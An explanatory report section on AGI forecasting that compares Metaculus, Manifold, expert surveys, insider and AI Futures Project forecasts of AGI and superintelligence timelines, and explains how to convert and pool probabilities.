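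This extrapolation assumes that forecasters will keep being surprised in the same direction and by the same amount. If the line had been reliable, forecasters could have looked at it in March 2023 and changed their dates immediately. The median had also drifted later through 2021 before it fell, so there was little reason to expect a straight line. On 13 October 2025, four days after the predicted crossing, the median was October 2033.

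The exercise was still a reasonable way to ask whether forecasters were reacting too slowly, because people who update slowly after a surprise produce trends that others can exploit. But you can't distinguish slow updating from several surprises in a row by looking at a graph of one question. You would need to check across many AI questions whether an upward move in the probability usually preceded another.

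### Shared evidence or copying?

Forecasts can move together because forecasters learn the same facts. When OpenAI releases a model, people on Metaculus and in LEAP can all try it and conclude that AI has improved without reading each other's forecasts. They may also identify the same risks separately. Longterm Wiki's copy of the weak AGI page lists a Chinese war over Taiwan among the factors that could affect the date, and Samotsvety's forecasters also considered a blockade or invasion. Both groups could have thought of this risk independently because Taiwan is important to chip production.

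Groups beyond Metaculus have also come to expect faster progress. In LEAP, superforecasters, experts and the public all raised their average estimates of AI's impact by 2040. LEAP's experts include dozens of economics professors, who are unlikely to have taken their opinions from LessWrong. But LEAP's AGI dates are much later than Metaculus's, partly because LEAP's definition of AGI is harder to meet. Shared evidence explains the direction of the change well, but the choice of forecasters could still explain some of the difference in dates.

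Comparison with machine learning researchers gives less support to the view that Metaculus forecasts are independent evidence. *2022 AI expert survey results* gives the researchers' median date for human-level AI as 2059, only two years earlier than in the 2016 survey. Metaculus's median date for general AI moved more than a decade earlier during 2022 alone. Its users may have been following each other, or paying closer attention to AI than many researchers outside the largest companies. The rapid progress since then supports the second explanation, at least for reasoning and coding.

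Several observations would help separate copying from a common response to evidence:

| Observation | Expected with shared evidence | Expected with copying |
|---|---|---|
| People forecast before seeing anyone else's date | Their dates are already close together | Their dates are much further apart |
| Metaculus hides the community prediction during a major AI release | Users still change their forecasts in the same direction | Users make smaller or less consistent changes |
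| An influential forecaster changes their date without new public evidence | Few others respond | Their readers soon make similar changes |
| Groups that don't read the same websites forecast repeatedly | They change direction at about the same time | They change later or not at all |

The XPT nearly met the first test because everyone forecast alone before joining a team. The superforecasters' dates then moved closer together while the experts' moved further apart, so discussion didn't reliably produce agreement.

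Metaculus has each user's forecasting history and could check whether people move toward the community prediction when there has been no important news. It could also open a new AGI question and hide everyone's forecasts for several months. LEAP can follow the same people before and after a major release, although its members may still read Metaculus. Adding AI systems as forecasters wouldn't settle whether the forecasts are independent, since developers train these systems on many of the same articles.

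## How soon after AGI do forecasters expect superintelligence?

In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was 28 months from weak AGI to superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at practically everything. People who study this period call it the "takeoff". The middle half of the forecast ran from about eight months to almost ten years, which is consistent with either a fast or a slow takeoff.

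### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus has two questions about how long after weak AGI superintelligence will arrive. Barnett's *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) asks about a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions but doesn't act in the world. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), by a user called casens, asks about superintelligent AI in general. Its topic tags include the Nobel Prize and RoboCup, a football contest for robots, so it seems to cover scientific discovery and physical skill.

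The forecasts for superintelligent AI in general were:

| Date of reading | Median (months) | Quartiles (months) | Chance of over 50 years | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 | 12.1 to 142 | 10.7% | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 | 8.2 to 120 | 12.1% | 320 |
| Late October 2025 | 32.8 | 9.5 to 135 | – | 332 |
| October 2026 | 28.1 | 8.5 to 117 | – | 357 |

The median fell by a year between the first two readings and has changed little since. New forecasters could have caused much of that fall. Under Metaculus's weighting formula, the 37 people who joined between those readings would have held about two-thirds of the weight if none of the earlier forecasters had updated their predictions.

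The median forecast for the interval from AGI to an oracle is shorter, at 19.7 months in November 2024 and 22.4 months in October 2025, as one would expect if an oracle needs no physical skills. But in October 2025, forecasters also gave a one-in-four chance that the oracle would take more than 159 months, compared with 135 months for superintelligent AI in general. These figures conflict, because the oracle can't take longer than an AI that is superintelligent at everything, which should also be able to answer questions. Only 240 people had forecast on the oracle, and they may have been a more sceptical group.

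### Why the range is so wide

The October 2026 lower quartile is about a third of the median, and the upper quartile is about four times the median. The upper quartile is much further from the median in months, but the two ratios are fairly similar. Forecasters are therefore unsure of the interval's order of magnitude.

The chart for superintelligent AI covers intervals of about one day to 50 years after weak AGI. In July 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the interval would exceed ten years and a 12.1% chance that it would exceed 50. These figures imply that if superintelligence hasn't arrived ten years after weak AGI, there is a roughly even chance that it will take at least another 40 years.

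Some people may expect such a long wait because they think the weak AGI tests are so easy that passing them provides little evidence about superintelligence. Others may expect a ban or a catastrophe, or doubt that superintelligence is possible. The published curve combines these views. In November 2024, forecasters on Barnett's question put a 16.1% probability on a wait of more than 30 years, which is where the chart ends.

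### Adding the interval to the date

In October 2026, the Metaculus median for weak AGI was 3 September 2027. Adding the forecast gap of 28.1 months between weak AGI and superintelligence gives early January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI, 8 November 2030. Taken literally, these forecasts put superintelligence before a system that could pass exams and build a model car. The conflict was larger a year earlier, when the same calculation gave July 2030 and the Metaculus median for general AI was June 2033.

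Much of this conflict comes from adding the medians, because the medians of two skewed distributions don't generally add up to the median of the total. To show why, this table splits each October 2026 forecast into four equally likely parts and uses one value for each part. The values fit the published quartiles but are otherwise illustrative. Each cell gives the total months from October 2026 to superintelligence.

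| Interval after weak AGI | Weak AGI now | In 5 months | In 20 months | In 75 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 8 | 23 | 78 |
| 15 months | 15 | 20 | 35 | 90 |
| 55 months | 55 | 60 | 75 | 130 |
| 260 months | 260 | 265 | 280 | 335 |

If the interval doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives, all 16 totals are equally likely. Half of them are 60 months or less and half are 75 months or more, so the median date falls between late 2031 and early 2033. Adding the two medians gives only 38 months, which is too low because a long delay at either stage is enough to make the total long.

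Adding the two medians would give the median date for superintelligence if an early weak AGI always came with a short interval and a late one with a long interval. In the AI Futures Project's model, early dates do tend to come with fast takeoffs, because some of the same assumptions produce both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, isn't sure this is right. He suspects that if AGI comes late, so much computing power will have accumulated that the takeoff could be extremely fast. Depending on which view is right, the Metaculus forecasts imply a median date for superintelligence between 2030 and about 2032.

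Superintelligence could appear to come before general AI for other reasons. Some forecasters may imagine superintelligence as a purely intellectual system that couldn't assemble the model car. Also, only 357 people had answered the interval question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, and those who choose to forecast superintelligence may expect it sooner than most. By early December 2026, the median for general AI had moved to April 2030, which removed most of the apparent conflict.

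### Manifold's bets on a six-month takeoff

The Manifold market *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* defines a fast takeoff as superintelligence arriving within six months of the first AGI and causing major disruption in the same period. In early 2025, the market had only 16 traders, who put a 42% chance on this happening before 2030 and a 76% chance on it happening later or never. The two chances should have added up to 100%, but they totaled 118%. Scaling them down to total 100% gives about a 36% chance of a fast takeoff before 2030.

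One or two examples from a list are enough to meet the disruption requirement, and the list includes mass layoffs in some fields and solutions to long-standing mathematical problems. AI was already solving such problems in 2026, but these solutions count only if an AGI or a superintelligence is responsible. The outcome therefore depends mostly on when experts agree that AGI and superintelligence exist.

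The Metaculus curve from October 2026 implies roughly a 20% chance of superintelligence within six months of weak AGI. Manifold's figure was higher even though it also required AGI before 2030. The gap may exist because the two forecasts start from different points. Experts might not agree that AGI exists until well after a system could pass the weak AGI tests, and by then superintelligence would be closer.

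Another market pairs Manifold's monthly poll on "weak" AGI with a second poll on "weak" superintelligence. It resolves "yes" if a majority votes yes on superintelligence within six months of a majority first voting yes on AGI, or if superintelligence gets a majority first. Neither poll defines its term, so if users are slow to call anything AGI, a short interval becomes more likely even if AI progress is no faster.

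### The AI Futures Project's model

Metaculus and Manifold publish numbers without an account of how the takeoff would happen. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has one, built around a series of milestones:

- An Automated Coder can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher makes human AI researchers obsolete.
- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) can do almost any intellectual work as well as the leading human specialists, or better.
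- An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is further ahead of the best humans than they are of the median professional. The gap has to be twice as large, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the model, automated coding speeds up research until the company runs short of computing power for experiments. After that, most of the gains come from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. AIs with better taste improve AI faster, but new ideas get harder to find. The speed of the takeoff depends largely on which effect is stronger.

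The project measures this with a ratio, b. Suppose AI speeds up research by some factor, and that factor doubles repeatedly. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes b times as long as the one before, n doublings take:

T = D × (1 − bⁿ) ÷ (1 − b)

With a first doubling of six months, five doublings take about 17 months if b is 0.7 and about 45 months if b is 1.2. The project's *AI 2027* forecast used a b of about 0.7. In the December 2025 model, the median was 1.2, but b was below 1 in 38% of simulations, which means better taste alone keeps progress accelerating in those runs. Growth in computing power shortens the takeoff further in the full model. Nobody has measured b for systems this advanced, and a plausible change in it can nearly triple the length of the takeoff.

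Eli Lifland adjusted the model's results to get his own forecast. The Metaculus figures below are interpolated from its October 2026 quartiles.

| Forecast | Superintelligence within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Model with Lifland's inputs, from Automated Coder | 26% | 43% |
| Lifland's own view, from Automated Coder | 30% | 60% |
| Metaculus, from weak AGI | About 32% | About 54% |

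Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The close match with Metaculus is partly a coincidence. An Automated Coder is probably harder to build than a system that passes the weak AGI tests, so Lifland starts counting from a later point, but his definition of superintelligence is also very demanding.

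The AI Futures Project revised the model in August 2026 to account for the time a company needs to train a new AI before the company can benefit from better software. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster at the project, set a minimum of six months for the step from Automated Coder to TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unknown bottlenecks. The project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, whereas Metaculus users should include that possibility. This is a reason to expect a longer interval on Metaculus.

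The project's latest update, from November, implies that part of the takeoff could be very short. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. A Superhuman AI Researcher did not yet exist and would normally come first, so their forecast gives at least the same chance that both milestones would arrive within about 14 months of the update, with an even shorter gap between them. The update also cites a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI reaches superintelligence in about a year if it can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone.

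### Does a superhuman researcher lead quickly to superintelligence?

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that superintelligence would soon follow AGI, because a company could immediately use AGI to build better AIs. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) replies that evidence of faster AI research doesn't show that the step to superintelligence is easy. An AI might master AI research, where experiments give clear results, and still lack the data to become an expert in other fields.

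Tadepalli identifies a weak point in the model. The AI Futures Project itself describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as "very rough". The November update relied most on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. This estimate is evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI will match the best lawyers or biologists. Mowshowitz's argument is still plausible, since a superhuman researcher might find ways to learn those skills from less data.

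Forecasters also disagree about whether rapid self-improvement will happen soon. Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that it will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

Inconsistent labels add to the confusion, because the AI Futures Project uses "AGI" for TED-AI in its charts and Tadepalli treats a forecast of TED-AI as a forecast of superintelligence. When TED-AI arrives, the takeoff is therefore still to come under the first usage but already over under the second.

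### If weak AGI is recognised late or never

The Metaculus interval depends on when someone shows that a system passes the weak AGI tests. Suppose a system that could pass them existed in 2026 and superintelligence arrives in 2031. If someone tests the 2026 system, the interval is about five years. If nobody runs the tests until 2030 and then uses a new model, the interval is about one year, even though AI advanced at the same speed. Metaculus can backdate weak AGI to when the successful system's abilities became public, but this doesn't correct the interval if nobody tests the older system.

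If nobody runs the weak AGI tests before superintelligence arrives, the superintelligent system might be the first to pass them, and the interval would be close to zero. In July 2025, forecasters gave a 1.2% chance that the interval would be less than a day. That seems low, since the weak AGI date depends so much on whether anyone runs the tests. If nobody ever does, the interval has no starting date, and Metaculus might have to annul the question. The question could also stay open for a very long time, since forecasting doesn't close until 2150.

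A long interval can also hide a fast takeoff. If developers take nine years to go from weak AGI to an Automated Coder and six months more to reach superintelligence, Metaculus will record nine and a half years, even though most people would experience the last six months as an explosion. To measure how fast AI improved near the end, forecasters would need questions about milestones closer to superintelligence, such as the time from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI.

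Even if superintelligence soon followed AGI, that wouldn't tell us how quickly the economy would change. In October 2025, Metaculus users' median forecast was that world output would first grow by 25% in a single year about 3.4 years after AGI. A year later, their median forecast for growth five years after AGI was only 7.4%. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless the boom is very brief, and few people had answered either question.

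## How can forecasts from platforms, surveys and insiders be compared and combined?

Published median dates for AGI range from 2027 to 2116. Comparing them requires converting each forecast into a probability of AGI by the same year, allowing for its age and checking that the definitions match. On that basis, the chance that AI will be able to do almost all cognitive work by the end of 2030 is about 7% for LEAP's experts and at least 35% to 65% for the AI Futures Project. Such forecasts can be combined by averaging, but the result depends heavily on the type of average used.

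### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from top AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) reports what 2,778 of them thought in October 2023. They were mainly asked when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and, separately, when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

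| Survey | Median for all tasks | Median for all jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | About 2060 | 2164 | About 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first, let alone 69 years later. In 2023 the survey randomly assigned each researcher one of the two questions, so the wording probably caused most of the gap. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, points out that many of the researchers had built a vision program or helped robot arms assemble cars, and may never have thought about human-level AI in these terms.

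The form of the question mattered too. Half the researchers gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and the other half gave the chance by a certain year. On the all-tasks target, the median answer reached 50% at 20 years in the first group and at 40 years in the second.

The researchers also did badly on nearer milestones. ChatGPT came out about three months after the 2022 survey and met five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years. They predicted that AI would become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although it had reached that standard in 2019. Alexander suspects that people pick a waiting time that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever year it is. Over the six years from 2016 to 2022, the typical milestone date moved three years later, whereas a constant waiting time would have moved it six.

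*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combines the 2023 all-tasks and all-jobs answers into one curve, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Its median is 26 years later than the all-tasks date, which Adamczewski found had been quoted far more widely than the all-jobs date. The combined curve corrects for this selective quotation, but it averages two answers that contradict each other. It also doesn't show how widely researchers disagreed. For 2048, the middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 60%.

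AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and released the results 21 months later, in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers had answered around the time that OpenAI announced o3. They expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054, a forecast that already looked far too late in the month of the release, when OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof.

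### Company insiders and the AI Futures Project

People who run AI companies see unreleased models that survey respondents and most forecasters don't, but they also have investors, customers and recruits to impress. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The following month, according to Digg, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg's term means an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is an easier target than matching the best scientists.

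Legg's forecast is more useful than Hassabis's because it has a probability and a deadline. Hassabis's "two to three years" could be a median, a most likely date or a hope. Todd found that events that company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months, so a cautious reader might multiply Hassabis's forecast by one to three, which gives two to nine years. That adjustment is based on short-term predictions, though, and may not hold over several years.

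The AI Futures Project has changed its dates quickly. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median moved partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him and he decided that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three.

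In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, their expert-level milestone, would exist before 2028.

The main cause was METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The project calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, its most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that level by November at less than 4%.

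The team then dated a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways, including these:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the automation of Anthropic's research and development | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

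The dates are close together, but the methods share inputs, since most rely on METR's estimate or on information from a single company, Anthropic. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a lower figure would move several of these dates later. The project also wants companies to pause or slow AI development, so some readers will suspect it of alarmism. But it has revised its dates in both directions, and its forecasters have staked their reputations on dates that are now very near.

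### The forecasts side by side

The table's common target is AI that, by the end of 2030, can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as a good professional. A bold "No" marks a forecast that readers can't compare with the others. Some probabilities are interpolated.

| Group and date | What has to happen | Incentive | Published forecast | Chance by end of 2030 | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
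| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weak AGI tests | Points | Median September 2027 | Over 75% | Easier target |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI tests | Points | Median November 2030 | 51% | Partly: adds robotics, omits long projects |
| Kalshi, April 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | Money | 44 cents, before 2030 | – | **No**: depends on OpenAI's choice of words |
| Manifold, May 2026 | AGI by 2030, with detailed criteria | Play money | 50% | About 50% | **No**: hardly any trading |
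| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Four tests, no robotics | Reciprocal scoring | Median 2060 | Under 5% | **No**: older than ChatGPT |
| XPT experts, 2022 | Four tests, no robotics | Reciprocal scoring | Median 2046 | Under 10% | **No**: older than ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | Adversarial Turing test | Reputation | Median 2041 | 31% | Only after allowing for its age |
| Good Judgment, May 2023 | AGI by 2070 | Paid project | 40% | – | **No**: deadline too distant |
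| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do all tasks | None | Median 2047 | Just under 20% | Harder target, old |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines can do all jobs | None | Median 2116 | Under 10% | Harder target, old |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open maths problem | None | Median about 2054 | – | **No**: a single skill |
| Economists, winter 2025–26 | A panel picks "rapid" as the best of three scenarios | Hourly pay | 14% | 14% | **No**: only has to be the closest match |
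| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree AI beats 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Payment | Median 2050, if before 2100 | About 7% | Close match |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Company's standing | Two to three years | – | **No**: no probability |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Company's standing | 65% before 2028 | At least 65% | Easier target |
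| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Reputation | 35% to 65% before 2028 | At least 35% to 65% | Close match, if nobody slows AI down |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | Undefined | Grades itself in public | "AGI 2027" | – | **No**: no definition |

None of these incentives rewards careful forecasts of AGI by 2030 well. The researchers earn nothing for accuracy, and the people with the most inside knowledge also gain the most if others believe their forecasts.

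### Making two forecasts comparable

A probability by a fixed year is easier to compare than a median, because two forecasts with the same median can disagree about the next few years. If a group has published its chance for a later year, the simplest conversion assumes the same chance of arrival in every year until then. Let P(T) be the published chance within T years. The chance within a shorter time t is:

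P(t) = 1 − (1 − P(T))^(t/T)

LEAP's experts gave roughly a 20% chance by the end of 2039, after allowing for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The Forecasting Research Institute closed the survey on 11 May 2026, so that deadline was 13.6 years away and the end of 2030 was 4.6 years away:

1 − 0.8^(4.6/13.6) ≈ 7%

If the experts thought AGI was less likely in the next few years than in the late 2030s, their real figure is lower. The conversion is also less reliable for more distant published dates, so a median of 2116 provides almost no information about 2030.

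Old forecasts need a further adjustment. In January 2023, Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. With a constant yearly chance, about 16 points of that fell before October 2026. If no system had met the definition by then, and the forecasters had learned nothing else, their chance would be:

(0.31 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.16) ≈ 18%

But they would have learned a lot, since AI improved faster than most people expected. One way to account for this is to apply the change in forecasts from a group that kept forecasting. Metaculus users gave general AI roughly a 25% chance by 2030 at the end of 2022 and 51% in October 2026, so their odds roughly tripled. The same change in odds would raise Samotsvety's 31% to about 58%. However, the 58% includes Metaculus users' reaction to the news, so anyone who pooled it with the Metaculus forecast would count that reaction twice.

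The same forecast therefore becomes 18% or 58%, depending on the adjustment. It is much better to ask the forecasters again or, if that isn't possible, to leave a forecast this old out of the average.

Definitions are the hardest part of comparing forecasts, because nobody knows how many years to add for a robotics test or subtract for a price limit. It is safer to rank the targets by difficulty. If AI has to meet an easier target on the way to a harder one, the easier one must be at least as likely by any given date. Metaculus forecasters give weak AGI a chance of 75% or more, so they should give AI that can do all cognitive work no higher a chance by the same date.

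Ranking definitions also shows when they can't explain a disagreement. TED-AI must match top experts, while LEAP's AI must beat only a 90th-percentile professional, yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder standard a far higher chance. LEAP also requires, among other things, a cost limit and agreement from a panel. Its experts answered before METR's report, and their forecasts take regulation into account. These differences could explain a few years, but most of the gap between 7% and at least 35% to 65% must come from different beliefs about AI.

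### Three ways to pool probabilities

Suppose three forecasters use the same definition and give AGI by 2030 chances of 1%, 31% and 45%. The obvious way to pool them is the arithmetic mean:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n = (0.01 + 0.31 + 0.45) ÷ 3 ≈ 26%

The second method averages odds instead. A probability p has odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so the three forecasts have odds of 0.0101, 0.449 and 0.818. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

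o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) = (0.0101 × 0.449 × 0.818)^(1/3) ≈ 0.155

Converting back gives:

p = o ÷ (1 + o) = 0.155 ÷ 1.155 ≈ 13%

The arithmetic mean of the three forecasts is 26%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 13%. The methods differ mainly in how they treat the forecaster who said 1%. If that forecaster had said 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would still be about 25%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to 7%. If the forecaster had said 0%, the geometric mean of odds would be zero, whatever the other two thought.

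The arithmetic mean is right when the forecasters rely on rival theories and you don't know which is true. The debate about AGI fits this description fairly well. For example, the first forecaster may think current methods will stall, while the other two think those methods will keep working. If you give each forecaster a one-in-three chance of having the right theory, your probability of AGI is the average, 26%.

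The geometric mean of odds is better when all the forecasters have thought carefully about their exact numbers, so that the difference between 1% and 0.1% is meaningful. It also gives the same result whether forecasters update on the same news before or after pooling. If all three learn something that triples the odds of AGI by 2030, the geometric method gives 32% either way, while the arithmetic method gives 44% if they update first and 51% if they pool first.

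There is little reason to take very small probabilities in AGI forecasts at face value. In the XPT's public survey, giving people a list of rare events changed their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric method on the researchers' forecasts because, for almost every year, some of their fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. Limiting the extreme answers avoids this problem, but the result then depends largely on the limits chosen. With limits of about 10% and 90%, the geometric method roughly reproduced the arithmetic mean.

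Adamczewski chose the median instead, which would be 31% in the example. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer forecasts are, and it gives the same curve whether the analyst pools probabilities at each date or dates at each probability. But he had "very low" confidence that it improved on the arithmetic mean. When he looked at forecasts for automating all jobs by 2080 or 2100, he found one large group near 0% and another near 100%, so no central number represents both.

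Averaging dates has the same problem. If one forecaster is certain AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain it will arrive in 2070, the average date is 2050, a year in which neither expects AGI to arrive. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a 50% chance to each of their dates.

The third method, extremising, pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%. It raises the odds to a power, a, greater than 1:

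o′ = o^a

With a = 1.5, the 13% becomes 6%, and the 26% becomes 17%. The rationale for extremising is that forecasters may each hold a different piece of evidence. If ten people with separate evidence all say 70%, someone with all ten pieces would be more confident than any of them. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project used extremising successfully on geopolitical questions.

Extremising is much harder to defend for AGI dates. Forecasters share most of their evidence, and their errors are probably correlated, so their agreement is a poor reason for extra confidence. Extremising also pushes probabilities away from 50%, which is not a natural starting point for a question such as "AGI by 2030", because the deadline is arbitrary. On a whole curve of dates, it lowers the probability of AGI by any date before the median and raises it for any date after, which narrows the range. On Metaculus's October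 2026 forecast for general AI, it would cut the chance of waiting past October 2036 from 25% to 16% without any new evidence.

### Weighted reviews and dashboards

An analyst who trusts some sources more than others can give each one a weight, w, with weights that add up to 1:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Epoch AI assigned weights to forecasts in its review of AI timelines, for which Samotsvety updated its forecast in January 2023. Among forecasts based on judgment, Epoch AI gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23. Samotsvety received more, while AI Impacts' survey, Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky each received less. The weights are public, so readers who disagree can substitute their own. But nobody had a long record of accuracy on AGI from which to calculate them.

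The choice of weights may matter less than the choice of average. If the forecaster who said 1% gets a weight of 0.2 and the others get 0.4 each, the arithmetic mean rises from 26% to 31%, and the geometric mean of odds rises from 13% to 21%. Switching between the two averages changes the result by at least 10 percentage points with either set of weights. Weights also can't correct for the same people appearing in more than one source.

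Some public dashboards automatically average the platforms' AGI dates. The average is convenient for following changes in mood, but it doesn't correspond to any definition of AGI. In October 2026, the average of Metaculus's two median dates was spring 2029. Adding LEAP's 2050 would have moved it to 2036. An average like this can also move the wrong way. If a system passed the weak AGI tests in 2027 and the dashboard dropped the resolved question, the average would jump more than a year and a half later, to the general AI date, even though AI had just reached a milestone.

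Lee more carefully lists the forecasts of the *State of AI Report*, the AI Futures Project and LEAP side by side with their definitions, without averaging them. Even so, such tables can quickly go out of date. Lee's appeared in mid-November 2026 with the AI Futures Project's April forecasts, two days after the project had published much earlier dates.

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from April 2026, reviews surveys, markets and models based on computing power. It finds that all of them have moved toward earlier dates, and treats this agreement as stronger evidence because the methods are independent. They are less independent than RAND suggests, since the forecasters follow the same news and often read the same models. The report is more convincing when it says that the field has very few resolved forecasts to test anyone's calibration, and that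 outsiders have seldom stress-tested the models that influence other forecasters.

RAND advises governments to use the forecasts as scenarios instead of pooling them into a best guess. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and RAND thinks they should prepare for early AGI in the same way. It also recommends setting triggers for a review of plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Scenario planning works well for cheap preparations that make sense whether the chance of early AGI is 7% or 50%, but less well for expensive choices, such as whether to redesign a ten-year training programme, because the right choice could depend on which number is correct.

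### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are a new source of forecasts. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), they now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, on the ForecastBench test and in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. The best are specialised systems from companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen, with general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system can answer almost at once, so anyone could ask for a new AGI forecast every day.

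That record may not carry over to AGI dates, because the systems earned it on questions that resolve quickly. Superforecasters' record has the same limitation. Both have also forecast AI progress less well than other subjects. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September. One surprise at 5% proves little, but Alexander notes that both kinds of forecaster have underestimated AI every year. Adding an AI forecast to a pool of human ones may therefore repeat the same underestimate.

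Testing the systems on past AI progress is also difficult. A model trained in 2026 was trained on data that includes events from 2025, so a good "forecast" of that year could be recall. An older model without that data is a weaker forecaster, so its results are a poor guide to how well the current one forecasts.

AI systems could be more useful for conditional questions, such as how likely AGI is by 2030 if the United States restricts large training runs. Prediction markets rarely offer these, partly because they have to refund everyone if the condition isn't met. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

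Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead readers about a policy's effect. Governments are most likely to restrict AI when it is advancing fast, so AGI by 2030 might be more likely in worlds with restrictions than in worlds without them, even if the restrictions slow AI down. To isolate the effect of the restrictions, a forecaster has to compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no background factors produce 1,024 combinations, which no human panel would attempt to work through but an AI system could. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing this kind of reasoning on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

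An AI system could also help measure the effect of definitions. In the 2023 survey, one group of researchers gave a median date of 2047 for all tasks and another gave 2116 for all jobs, so the results don't show whether any individual researcher would have answered inconsistently. An AI system can answer both questions, and hundreds of variations on them, in separate sessions. There would be good reason to distrust its date if it moved by decades when only the wording changed, though a date that stayed the same could still be wrong.
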